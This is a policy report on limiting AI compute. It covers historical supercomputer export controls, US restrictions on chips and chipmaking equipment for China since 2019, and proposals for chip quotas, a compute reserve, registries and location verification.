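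Export controls probably held Indian scientists back for several years, but they also helped create a new supplier of supercomputers. In 1986 India's weather bureau got a Cray, but with safeguards that kept the country's other scientists from using it. Frustrated by the restrictions and the price, Indian engineers built their own supercomputers from commercially available processors. By 1992 they had one with a theoretical peak of 1.5 billion operations a second, roughly eight times the export limit at the time. They later installed more than 30 in India and abroad, including in Russia.

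For later years, the simplest measure of delay is how long a given speed stayed restricted. In 1995 computing centres were already using 16-processor Cray C90s rated at 21,125 MTOPS, but a civilian buyer in China could not import a computer that fast without a licence until August 2000. This suggests a delay of at least five years for a buyer whom the US government refused. The delay was much shorter for most buyers, because the government usually approved civilian sales and by 1999 was setting limits according to what Intel was about to sell. Computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. Of the 4,092 fast computers the United States approved for tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, only 141 needed a licence.

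The export limits do not appear to have slowed hardware progress. Computer makers warned that losing exports would reduce their research budgets, but McLoughlin and Fergusson's trade figures give little support to this warning in the case of China, the main market in dispute, which bought about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004. Manufacturers could still sell their best products to nearly all of their customers, so they had strong reason to keep improving them.

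### What a fixed number does

A fixed limit on computer speed gets stricter every year because it covers more machines as computers get faster. If the fastest available computers double in speed every two years, a limit set at half their speed will be one sixty-fourth of their speed ten years later. The 2,000-MTOPS limit covered servers when the government announced it in 1995, and four years later it also covered personal computers.

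In practice governments don't leave such a limit alone for ten years. Complaints build up until officials raise it, often by a lot. The civilian limit for tier 3 stayed at 7,000 MTOPS from January 1996 to July 1999, and then rose 27-fold in five steps over two and a half years. As a result it was sometimes too strict and sometimes, as in 2002, ahead of the market. (American limits on AI chips for China have the same problem.)

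One remedy is to index the limit. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and sought a better way to index them. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to stay close to the speed of the world's 250th fastest computer for at least a couple of years, so a rule could have set the limit at that speed and updated it automatically.

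An indexed limit suits a government that wants to preserve a lead over its rivals, because everyone advances together. It is of little use to a committee that wants to keep anyone from building AGI, since the limit would sooner or later reach the compute AGI requires. Such a committee would need a fixed limit, and might have to lower it as better software reduced the compute required. Ordinary computers would keep getting closer to that limit, so the committee would eventually have to restrict them as well, or stop them from improving.

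## US controls on chips and chipmaking machines for China since 2019

Since 2019 the United States and its allies have tried to hold back advanced computing in China by denying it the best chipmaking machines and the advanced chips sold by Nvidia and its competitors. Without those machines, Chinese fabs struggle to make advanced chips themselves. Denying China finished chips works within months but is easier to get around than denying it machines, which takes years to have much effect. The aim is to stay ahead of China, not to slow Moore's law elsewhere, but the controls are the fullest test so far of whether governments can hold back chip progress in a large country determined to continue.

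The main regulator is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. It can require a licence for exports of particular goods, or for sales to any company on its Entity List. It also claims authority over many foreign goods if their makers use American technology. Nearly every advanced fab uses American technology, so BIS can forbid a Taiwanese company from making chips for a Chinese one.

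| Date | What China can make | What China can buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | The Netherlands blocks EUV machines | Huawei goes on the Entity List |
| 2020 | TSMC stops making chips for Huawei | |
| October 2022 | Limits on American chipmaking tools | Limits on fast AI chips |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more machines | Tighter limits on AI chips (October) |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | |
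| January 2025 | Stricter checks on foreign fabs' customers | "Diffusion rule" for the whole world, withdrawn in May |
| April 2025 | | Nvidia's H20 needs a licence; the US relents in July |
| January 2026 | | Nvidia's faster H200 becomes eligible for licences |
| November 2026 | Stricter checks on foreign fabs' customers | Limits on renting chips abroad |

### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. The American government objected, the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

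But SMIC could still buy the previous type of machine, which prints with deep ultraviolet light (DUV). This light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, against 13.5 for EUV, so a fab has to build up fine patterns in several rounds, and each extra round adds cost and another chance of a mistake. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip and reconstructed how SMIC made one of these patterns. SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart, coats their sides and removes the original lines, so that each leaves two thinner ones. Repeating this leaves lines 32 nanometres apart.

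SMIC's newest process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, which dates from 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that N+3 is still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes, which also first appeared in 2020. Huawei's phone chip made with N+3 came out in late 2025, so SMIC is at least five years behind. It was about three years behind when it first shipped 7-nanometre chips in 2021.

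Huawei is the best case for judging the controls' effect because it is fairly clear what chips it would have had without them. It was one of TSMC's largest customers, the only one to use TSMC's first EUV process, and, with Apple, among the first to use the 5-nanometre process. The controls ended this supply in late 2020. Five years later, Huawei's best phone chip has fewer transistors per square millimetre than the one TSMC was making for it in 2020.

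It is less clear that the controls have reduced the rate at which density improves in China. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and expects its successor, which Huawei's AI chips will probably use from late 2028, to be only 20% denser. At that pace, density doubles about once a decade. But Epoch's figures imply that TSMC's density will rise hardly any faster, from 224 million in the process for Nvidia's 2026 chips to a bit over 250 million for the 2028 generation. TSMC's chips should stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. A twofold gap used to equal two years of progress, but it now equals considerably more because progress at the leading edge has slowed as well.

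SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work. They are probably poor for large chips. If flaws are scattered evenly over the wafer, the yield falls exponentially with the size of the chip:

yield ≈ e^(−flaws per unit of area × area of the chip)

Huawei's 2025 AI chip joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. Its 2026 successor, which depends much more on SMIC, joins two of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch thinks the likely reason for the change is yield, the share of pieces that work. As an illustration, if half of Huawei's 140-square-millimetre phone chips worked, about 14% of 400-square-millimetre pieces would work, and about 4% of 665-square-millimetre pieces. Real yields can be better than this, since designers can switch off faulty parts of a chip.

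TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) went further and judged that N+3 would not be a viable process for such chips at all. That looks too strong, since Huawei is making its 2026 AI chips on N+3, according to Epoch, though perhaps at a high cost per working chip. SMIC also has too little capacity to meet demand. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count fifteen Chinese AI chip designers competing for it.

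A Chinese EUV machine would remove much of this handicap. In 2025 a laboratory in Shenzhen reportedly had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch expects Chinese EUV machines to arrive only after 2030, more than a decade after the Dutch government withheld the licence.

### The memory shortage

Memory currently limits Huawei's output of AI chips more than lithography does. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the restriction applies to the Korean makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, because BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology.

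By the time the rule came, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, which Epoch estimates was enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the restriction will have taken about two years to start limiting production. A committee that planned to restrict a component would also face stockpiling unless it acted without warning.

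Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as the year before. About 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make. Another 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 would use memory smuggled more recently. Only the remaining 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output of about 23 million. World sales of AI compute have been growing 2.5× a year, and at that rate the gap equals about three and a half years of growth. Huawei's output for the full year is smaller than what the industry sold in the third quarter of 2024 alone.

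The gap per dollar is narrower. If Huawei's best chip of 2026 sells for about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Price-performance is improving by 49% a year, so Huawei's customers would be about three years behind. The two chips offer roughly equal memory speed per dollar, and memory speed matters more than arithmetic for some uses of AI, such as generating text.

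With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, estimates vary widely. If Chinese memory makers expand as fast as in the most optimistic forecasts, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, not far below the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but that would do little to reassure a committee concerned with an absolute amount of compute, such as the amount needed for AGI.

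Chinese state media are more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, writes that Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

### Chips that fit under the limit

Like the computer thresholds of the 1990s, the limits on finished chips were known numbers that manufacturers could design products to stay under. The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the originals. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used H800s to train the model that made it famous.

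A year later BIS dropped the test for links and used two others:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

performance density = total processing performance ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

According to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), the rule covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density was 5.92 or more. An H100 has a total of about 15,800. The total is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so a manufacturer gains nothing by switching to less precise numbers. The density test stops a seller from offering several small, efficient chips that a buyer can combine.

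The density test is about as close as any government has come to legally limiting what Moore's law improves. A chip rated just under 4,800 would need an area of more than 811 square millimetres to pass the test, and fabs can't print a single piece of silicon larger than about 850 square millimetres. So a seller could offer that much computing only on silicon that used its area inefficiently.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 was just under 2,400, a lower threshold above which exporters would at least have had to notify BIS. It did arithmetic about 15% as fast as the H100, but Nvidia could give it faster memory because the rule did not mention memory. GAO had complained about the same omission in the 1990s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost $18 billion worth of H20s imported by Chinese companies before BIS required a licence for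 them in April 2025. Together, those chips could do about as much arithmetic as 220,000 H100s.

By those two figures, Chinese buyers paid roughly $82,000 for each H100-equivalent of arithmetic, when an H100 cost about $25,000. This overstates what the limit cost them, because they wanted the H20 mostly for its memory, but even a leaky limit seems to have made arithmetic two or three times as expensive in China.

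Thresholds may still be useful even if companies redesign chips to get around them, but the regulator has to revise the thresholds about as often as Nvidia designs a chip. BIS took a year to close the loophole that the H800 used and about a year and a half to close the next one.

### Smuggled and rented chips

*Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the AI compute in the country. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst was 452,000. The shipments alleged in indictments and press investigations alone add up to nearly 300,000, although courts have not yet tested most of those allegations. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Trade statistics are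 also suspicious. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything. Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing and is under investigation for supplying Chinese customers. Huang said that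 Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating.

Smuggling weakened the limit a good deal but did not defeat it. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are only about 3% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. With smuggled chips, it was roughly 8%. China has the world's second-largest economy and many of its best AI researchers, so its share would surely have been several times higher without controls.

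Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, which until recently was mostly legal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented Western computing and imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips. Epoch's figures imply about 2 million inside China. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but rented chips must account for part of the difference.

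BIS had long regulated the movement of goods, which did not cover remote use of computers in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2026 a new rule addressed this by attaching a condition to the chips. A data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

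The regulated area keeps growing, as it did in the 1990s. BIS began with exports to China, and seven years later it is licensing data centres in Brazil.

### From a quota for the world to a fee on sales

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the most ambitious of these controls, the "diffusion rule", which sorted all countries into three tiers. It would have let close allies buy AI chips almost freely, barred sales to China and similar countries, and given most of the world national quotas of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, with ways for trusted companies to get more. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls it "a technocratic tour de force" but raises concerns about the damage to allies and partners. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply.

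The rule was the closest any government has come to a worldwide quota on computing hardware. Unfortunately for this report, nobody got to see it work. Its fate suggests that a government can draft such a quota, and that one election can undo it.

The Trump administration then went back and forth on chip sales to China. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. In December it announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which is about 6.7 times as fast at arithmetic as the H20 and more than three times the 2023 limit. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, told The New York Times that the decision was "nuts". In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect by replacing the presumption of denial for licence applications with case-by-case review.

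The new policy caps sales to China at 50% of what the manufacturer sells to American customers, requires checks to prevent military use, and gives the US government 25% of the price, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* (2026). IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips. Since an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, a full quota would supply about as much compute as Huawei's total output for 2026. IAPS, a think tank critical of the sales, also argues that nobody can feasibly check who uses the chips once they are in China.

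By late February nobody had delivered any H200s, partly because the Chinese government was slow to allow imports. China had restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its own restrictions on that chip. It approved some H200 purchases, with limits meant to protect Chinese chipmakers.

### Did the controls buy time or build a rival?

Defenders of the controls can cite nearly all the evidence above. Chinese companies have a small and shrinking share of the world's AI compute, SMIC is stuck on a process from 2020, and Huawei's newest AI chip is half as fast as one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but had to go back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

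The opposing view is that the controls' effects are temporary, because the controls created the industry that will end them. Before 2019 Huawei had little reason to use SMIC, because it could use TSMC. Now every Chinese AI company has to take domestic chips seriously, and their money pays for SMIC's improvements. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, cites industry observers who think the switch to domestic chips is irreversible whatever the United States does. India's supercomputer industry also began largely in response to US export restrictions.

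The Brookings commentary makes the American version of this case. It argues that the controls keep American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones, while Chinese firms produce good AI models anyway, including one that relied entirely on domestic chips. It accepts that a strict blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close, but says it is not, because AI progress had levelled off. That was wrong, as AI has improved very quickly since February. By the commentary's own reasoning, the case for strict controls is now much stronger.

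Huang's argument, which does not depend on a plateau, is that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, whereas tighter controls push them towards self-reliance faster. But China's government seems to have noticed this dependence, and it is trying so hard to end it that continued sales can't preserve it. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, well before any of these controls, and it has turned away American chips that it could have bought.

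Still, the controls probably did speed up China's industry somewhat. The question is whether they sped it up by more than they took away, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, has numbers that help. It compares two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese firms can rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States stops the smuggling and renting and cancels the H200 licences. Rhodium then estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese firms in 2030:

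| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looser policy | 5× | 3× |
| Stricter policy | 17× | 5× |

If the policy has no effect on Chinese production, the stricter one is clearly better at preserving the US lead. If Huang is completely right about incentives, so that strict controls cause Chinese production to grow quickly and loose ones cause it to grow slowly, the lead in 2030 is 5× under either policy. Even on this assumption, which is the most favourable to selling, selling would not put the United States further ahead in 2030, and its lead would be smaller in the meantime. Rhodium puts the gap in 2027 at 12× under the stricter policy and 7× under the looser one.

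The case for selling to China could still rest on two arguments. The first is the considerable revenue. The second is that after 2030, a Chinese industry that had grown quickly might catch up completely and make its own lithography machines, leaving no chokepoint for anyone to use. Nobody has good estimates for that period. How much that period matters depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous or decisive, which is why Anthropic and many officials who favour strict controls talk about a window of a few years.

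Rhodium reports another argument from that camp: if the United States wants to slow its own AI development for safety's sake, it can do so only while China is slowed down too. On this view, the export controls make a domestic speed limit possible. But they can also make a joint limit on chips harder to negotiate, because after seven years of US controls China has little reason to trust an American proposal.

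Rhodium thinks the United States will most likely never commit to either policy. This may be worse than committing to either one, because China will prepare to lose access to the chips whether or not it can buy them this year.

### A small bureau with powerful neighbours

In 2024, BIS had a budget of about $190 million and fewer than 600 staff to handle all US export controls, from chips to chemicals. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth thirteen times that budget. A small agency facing one of the most valuable companies in the world is an obvious candidate for what economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate.

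The best evidence of it concerns Megaspeed. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it then held up an Entity List designation for months, although the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and others were pressing for one. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had made the matter front-page news. (US officials reportedly suspect the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, and Huang told senators of not believing it.)

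The November rule on rented chips also had an odd origin. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Apparently the rest of the government wanted stricter controls than BIS did and went around it. This is somewhat reassuring about regulatory capture, because capturing one agency was not enough to stop the rule, but going around the regulator is a less reassuring way to run a permanent policy.

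The 25% cut gives the government, as well as industry, an interest in sales. If Nvidia filled the quota of 890,000 chips at around $25,000 each, the government's share would be more than $5 billion, or almost thirty times BIS's 2024 budget. Nvidia also has support higher up in the government. Huang was briefly out of the job in November, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that President Trump telephoned twice in that time. The same article reports that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

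Politicians of both parties now say they want to take some of this discretion away. At the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The House had already voted 369 to 22 in January for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over rented computing, but Gear Live reports that the Senate version was still waiting for a vote in the summer. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly to close the gap.

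Three other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, have moved faster. The House's annual defence bill included all three on 8 December 2026, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking machines as tightly as the United States does, including some of the DUV machines that SMIC depends on. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales, so a future president could no longer reopen the trade just by having BIS change a rule.

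## The compute governance proposal: quotas and monitoring for AI chips

Compute governance would use chokepoints in the chip supply chain to regulate everyone, including the leading companies and countries, whereas American export controls use them to hold back one rival. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for compute governance. Its 19 authors, several of them then at OpenAI, describe what governments could do with control over compute but disagree about how much of it governments should do.

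Developing AI takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. The paper argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties:

- **Detectability.** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost.
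- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** A few firms dominate several of the steps in making an AI chip.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four, and no other input high on any. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA encryption as an example of how badly regulating an algorithm can go.

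### The four properties in 2026

Large data centres are still easy to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites reliably spot sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. A site a tenth of that size is harder to identify because it has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

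A site just small enough to miss, with 10,000 H100s, could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. This uses the assumptions in Sastry and colleagues' cost estimates that each chip can perform at best 990 trillion operations a second and achieves 30% of that in practice. The site would need ten years to match the largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Our World in Data puts at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, but it could repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, in under three months. If the owner is deliberately hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in about a year.

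Tracing chips is harder than spotting big buildings. Of 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents), Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but has identified the data centres for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch relies on public sources, so inspectors with legal powers should do better.

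Excludability gives governments only limited control, because whoever holds a chip decides who can use it, and the holder is usually not the government. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the US government could cut off a customer almost anywhere by ordering those companies to do so. It cannot do this with chips that smugglers have already taken into China.

Chips have proved easy to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at over 15 million H100-equivalents using only earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news stories. Choosing the right unit is harder. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the amount of work the world's chips can do in running AI agents grew by 4.6×, while raw computing speed grew by 2.6×. A quota set in operations per second would not have captured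 more than a third of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Training runs are also harder to measure than chips. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

Chip design has become less concentrated since 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%. Google's chips are now a serious alternative. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026. But this change makes little difference to a regulator, because Google, unlike Huawei, depends on the same few factories as Nvidia.

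### Watching the fastest route

Under compute governance, regulators would monitor AI chips, which the fastest known path to AGI requires, rather than try to cover every path. This is the proposal's answer to the objection that no regulator can cover them all. Every leading developer trains very large neural networks on very large numbers of chips. Better algorithms don't change this much, since a company that finds a more efficient method can use it in its big data centres too. Sastry and colleagues expect the compute needed for any particular ability to fall each year, while the compute needed for the best model of the day rises. As long as more compute produces better AI, new dangers should appear first among the few developers with the most chips.

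This argument works better for monitoring than for a cap. If governments let the leading developers advance under supervision, those developers stay ahead of small or hidden groups and can use their lead to build defences against what such groups will be able to do later. The paper suggests cybersecurity and protection against biological weapons. A cap that holds the leaders at a fixed level can only delay the loss of their lead, because everyone else eventually catches up as their methods improve.

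### A quota, or a central bank for chips

Sastry and colleagues say the simplest way to change the overall pace of AI is a quota on the amount of AI compute that factories may produce each year. The quota would limit the compute available for AI and slow its growth, which might give safety research time to catch up.

They also list several drawbacks. A quota would raise prices, which would be worst for buyers who already struggle to afford chips. It would discourage investment in fabs, which many governments are trying to encourage. It would not let officials choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out. A country that limited output alone might fall behind, and they see reason to doubt that rival blocs could agree on a common limit.

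Chipmakers would probably also oppose a quota. Limiting output can raise an industry's profits, as it did for Japanese memory makers in the late 1980s. But Sastry and colleagues point out that AI chipmakers already have enough market power to charge high prices, so cutting output further would probably reduce their profits. That argument is convincing for Nvidia but may be less true of the three firms that make high-bandwidth memory, which compete more directly and might welcome a government that stopped them all from expanding at once.

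The paper's alternative is a "compute reserve". A government, or a group of governments, would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices and release them at whatever pace it thought safe. For example, it might review the evidence every six months and fill only half of each order, keeping the other half until the next review. Chipmakers would still have customers, and so a reason to build fabs. The paper compares the reserve to central banks, the OPEC oil cartel and the American petroleum reserve.

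Unlike oil, chips lose value quickly in storage. Buying a year's supply for the reserve would also cost around $330 billion if spending on AI chips grew in 2026 as fast as in recent years. The government could recover some of the money by renting out the chips for graphics or for less risky AI projects, but then it would be running one of the world's largest cloud companies.

*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a reply to the paper in the newsletter From the New World, agrees that hardware is by far the easiest part of AI to restrict, but argues that there is "no substantive difference" between the reserve and nationalising the chip supply. It also objects to a registry of chips, arguing that states rarely demand detailed records of something and then leave it alone. American export controls have spread from chip sales to rented computing, which gives some support to this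 worry. The reply says that a neutral cap on compute would in theory be the best compromise between those who fear AI and those who want it faster, but that politics is unlikely to produce one.

Sastry and colleagues share some of these worries. They write that societies rarely trust policymakers with power over the pace of a whole technical field, and they leave open whether doing so here would be wise. They would exclude consumer hardware and other small-scale computing from the rules. This would protect most people's privacy but would not stop a government from favouring one AI company over another.

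### What halving output would do

Suppose that the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and is making 33 million a year. These are rough extrapolations from the 13 million sold in 2025 and the growth rate in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which is about 2.5× a year. If no chips retire,

total after five years = 50 million + the output of each of the five years

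A quota that "halves output" could allow half of what the industry would otherwise have made each year, or it could fix output at half of the 2026 level, which is 16.5 million a year. The table shows the total at the end of 2031, in millions of H100-equivalents, and how long the quota would delay the world in reaching that total.

| Growth of output without a quota | No quota | Half of what firms would have made | Fixed at 16.5 million a year |
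| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 215 | 130 (2.5 years late) | 130 (2.5 years late) |
| 1.5× a year | 700 | 380 (1.4 years late) | 130 (3.5 years late) |
| 2.5× a year | 5,400 | 2,700 (9 months late) | 130 (4 years late) |

The first kind of quota has little effect when the industry is growing fast. If output doubles every nine months, halving it delays AI developers by nine months. The fixed quota is much stricter, since five years of production under it would add as much compute as one year of unrestricted growth at the recent rate.

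The bottom row is unlikely because it would require spending more than $13 trillion a year on AI hardware and data centres by 2031. The middle row is roughly what better chips would deliver if spending stopped growing.

Chips wear out, typically after 3 to 6 years according to Epoch AI. In the long run, the stock of working chips equals yearly output times lifespan, so a quota of 16.5 million H100-equivalents a year would sustain a stock of between 50 and 100 million. Even the strict version would leave the world with at least as much compute as it has now.

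On the same assumptions as before, the 50 million H100-equivalents that already exist could together perform about 500 training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's in a year. Nobody could link them all together for one run, and most are busy with other work, but a quota on new chips would still leave plenty of room for larger training runs. A government that wanted to prevent these would also need to regulate how developers use the chips they have.

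### Hardware overhang

Limiting the use of chips creates its own problem if factories keep making them. Suppose governments capped the size of training runs for five years but did not limit chip production. In the middle row of the table, the stock of chips would grow fourteenfold in that time. If the cap then ended, because a treaty collapsed or a new government withdrew, developers could quickly start training runs far larger than any before, with no experience of the sizes in between. Bostrom worried about this hardware overhang, and it is one of the better arguments for limiting chip production itself.

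Under the fixed production quota, the stock would have grown less than threefold, and developers could not quickly get more. Sastry and colleagues note that lifting a quota might not increase output for several years, because new fabs take that long to build. They count this delay as a drawback, but it is an advantage to someone worried about overhang. The compute reserve is worse at preventing overhang, since any chips it holds back are an overhang that officials could release in a day.

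A cap on use would reduce chip production somewhat, because companies don't buy chips they can't use. But a cap on training would still let companies buy chips for serving customers, and they could switch many of those chips to training when the cap ended.

Governments could also raise a cap in steps, so that developers use up the overhang gradually. That would work as long as governments kept control of the cap, but the American diffusion rule lasted only four months.

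A more basic reply is that a jump after five years may still be better than no delay. The jump would at most bring AI to where it would have been anyway, and safety researchers would have had five more years to work. But they may need to study more capable models to make progress, and then much of their work would have to happen during the jump, when they had the least time. The case for a use cap depends a good deal on how much progress safety researchers can make without new models, which is uncertain.

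Production quotas also wouldn't remove overhang completely. Software would keep improving, so each existing chip could do more when the restrictions ended, and fabs could switch quickly from phone chips to AI chips. The ease of switching is another reason to apply a quota to memory or packaging instead.

### Registries, location checks and limits built into chips

Governments would need ways to check where chips are and what they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and rates how close each is to working. Some get more than one rating, depending on how ambitious the version is.

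| Readiness | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Usable now | inspections, export controls, cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use |
| Near-term engineering | chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | secure counting of operations on the chip, off-switches, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained |
| Speculative | chips that run large jobs only with several governments' approval, limits on links between chips |

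A registry would give each AI chip an ID and record every transfer from the factory onwards. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to make unregistered "ghost chips", because nobody could secretly build a fab that came close to the leading edge. The registry would miss chips sold before it began, unless their owners declared them.

Location checks use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer:

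greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Beijing. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy, so the system needs several dozen servers around the world. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

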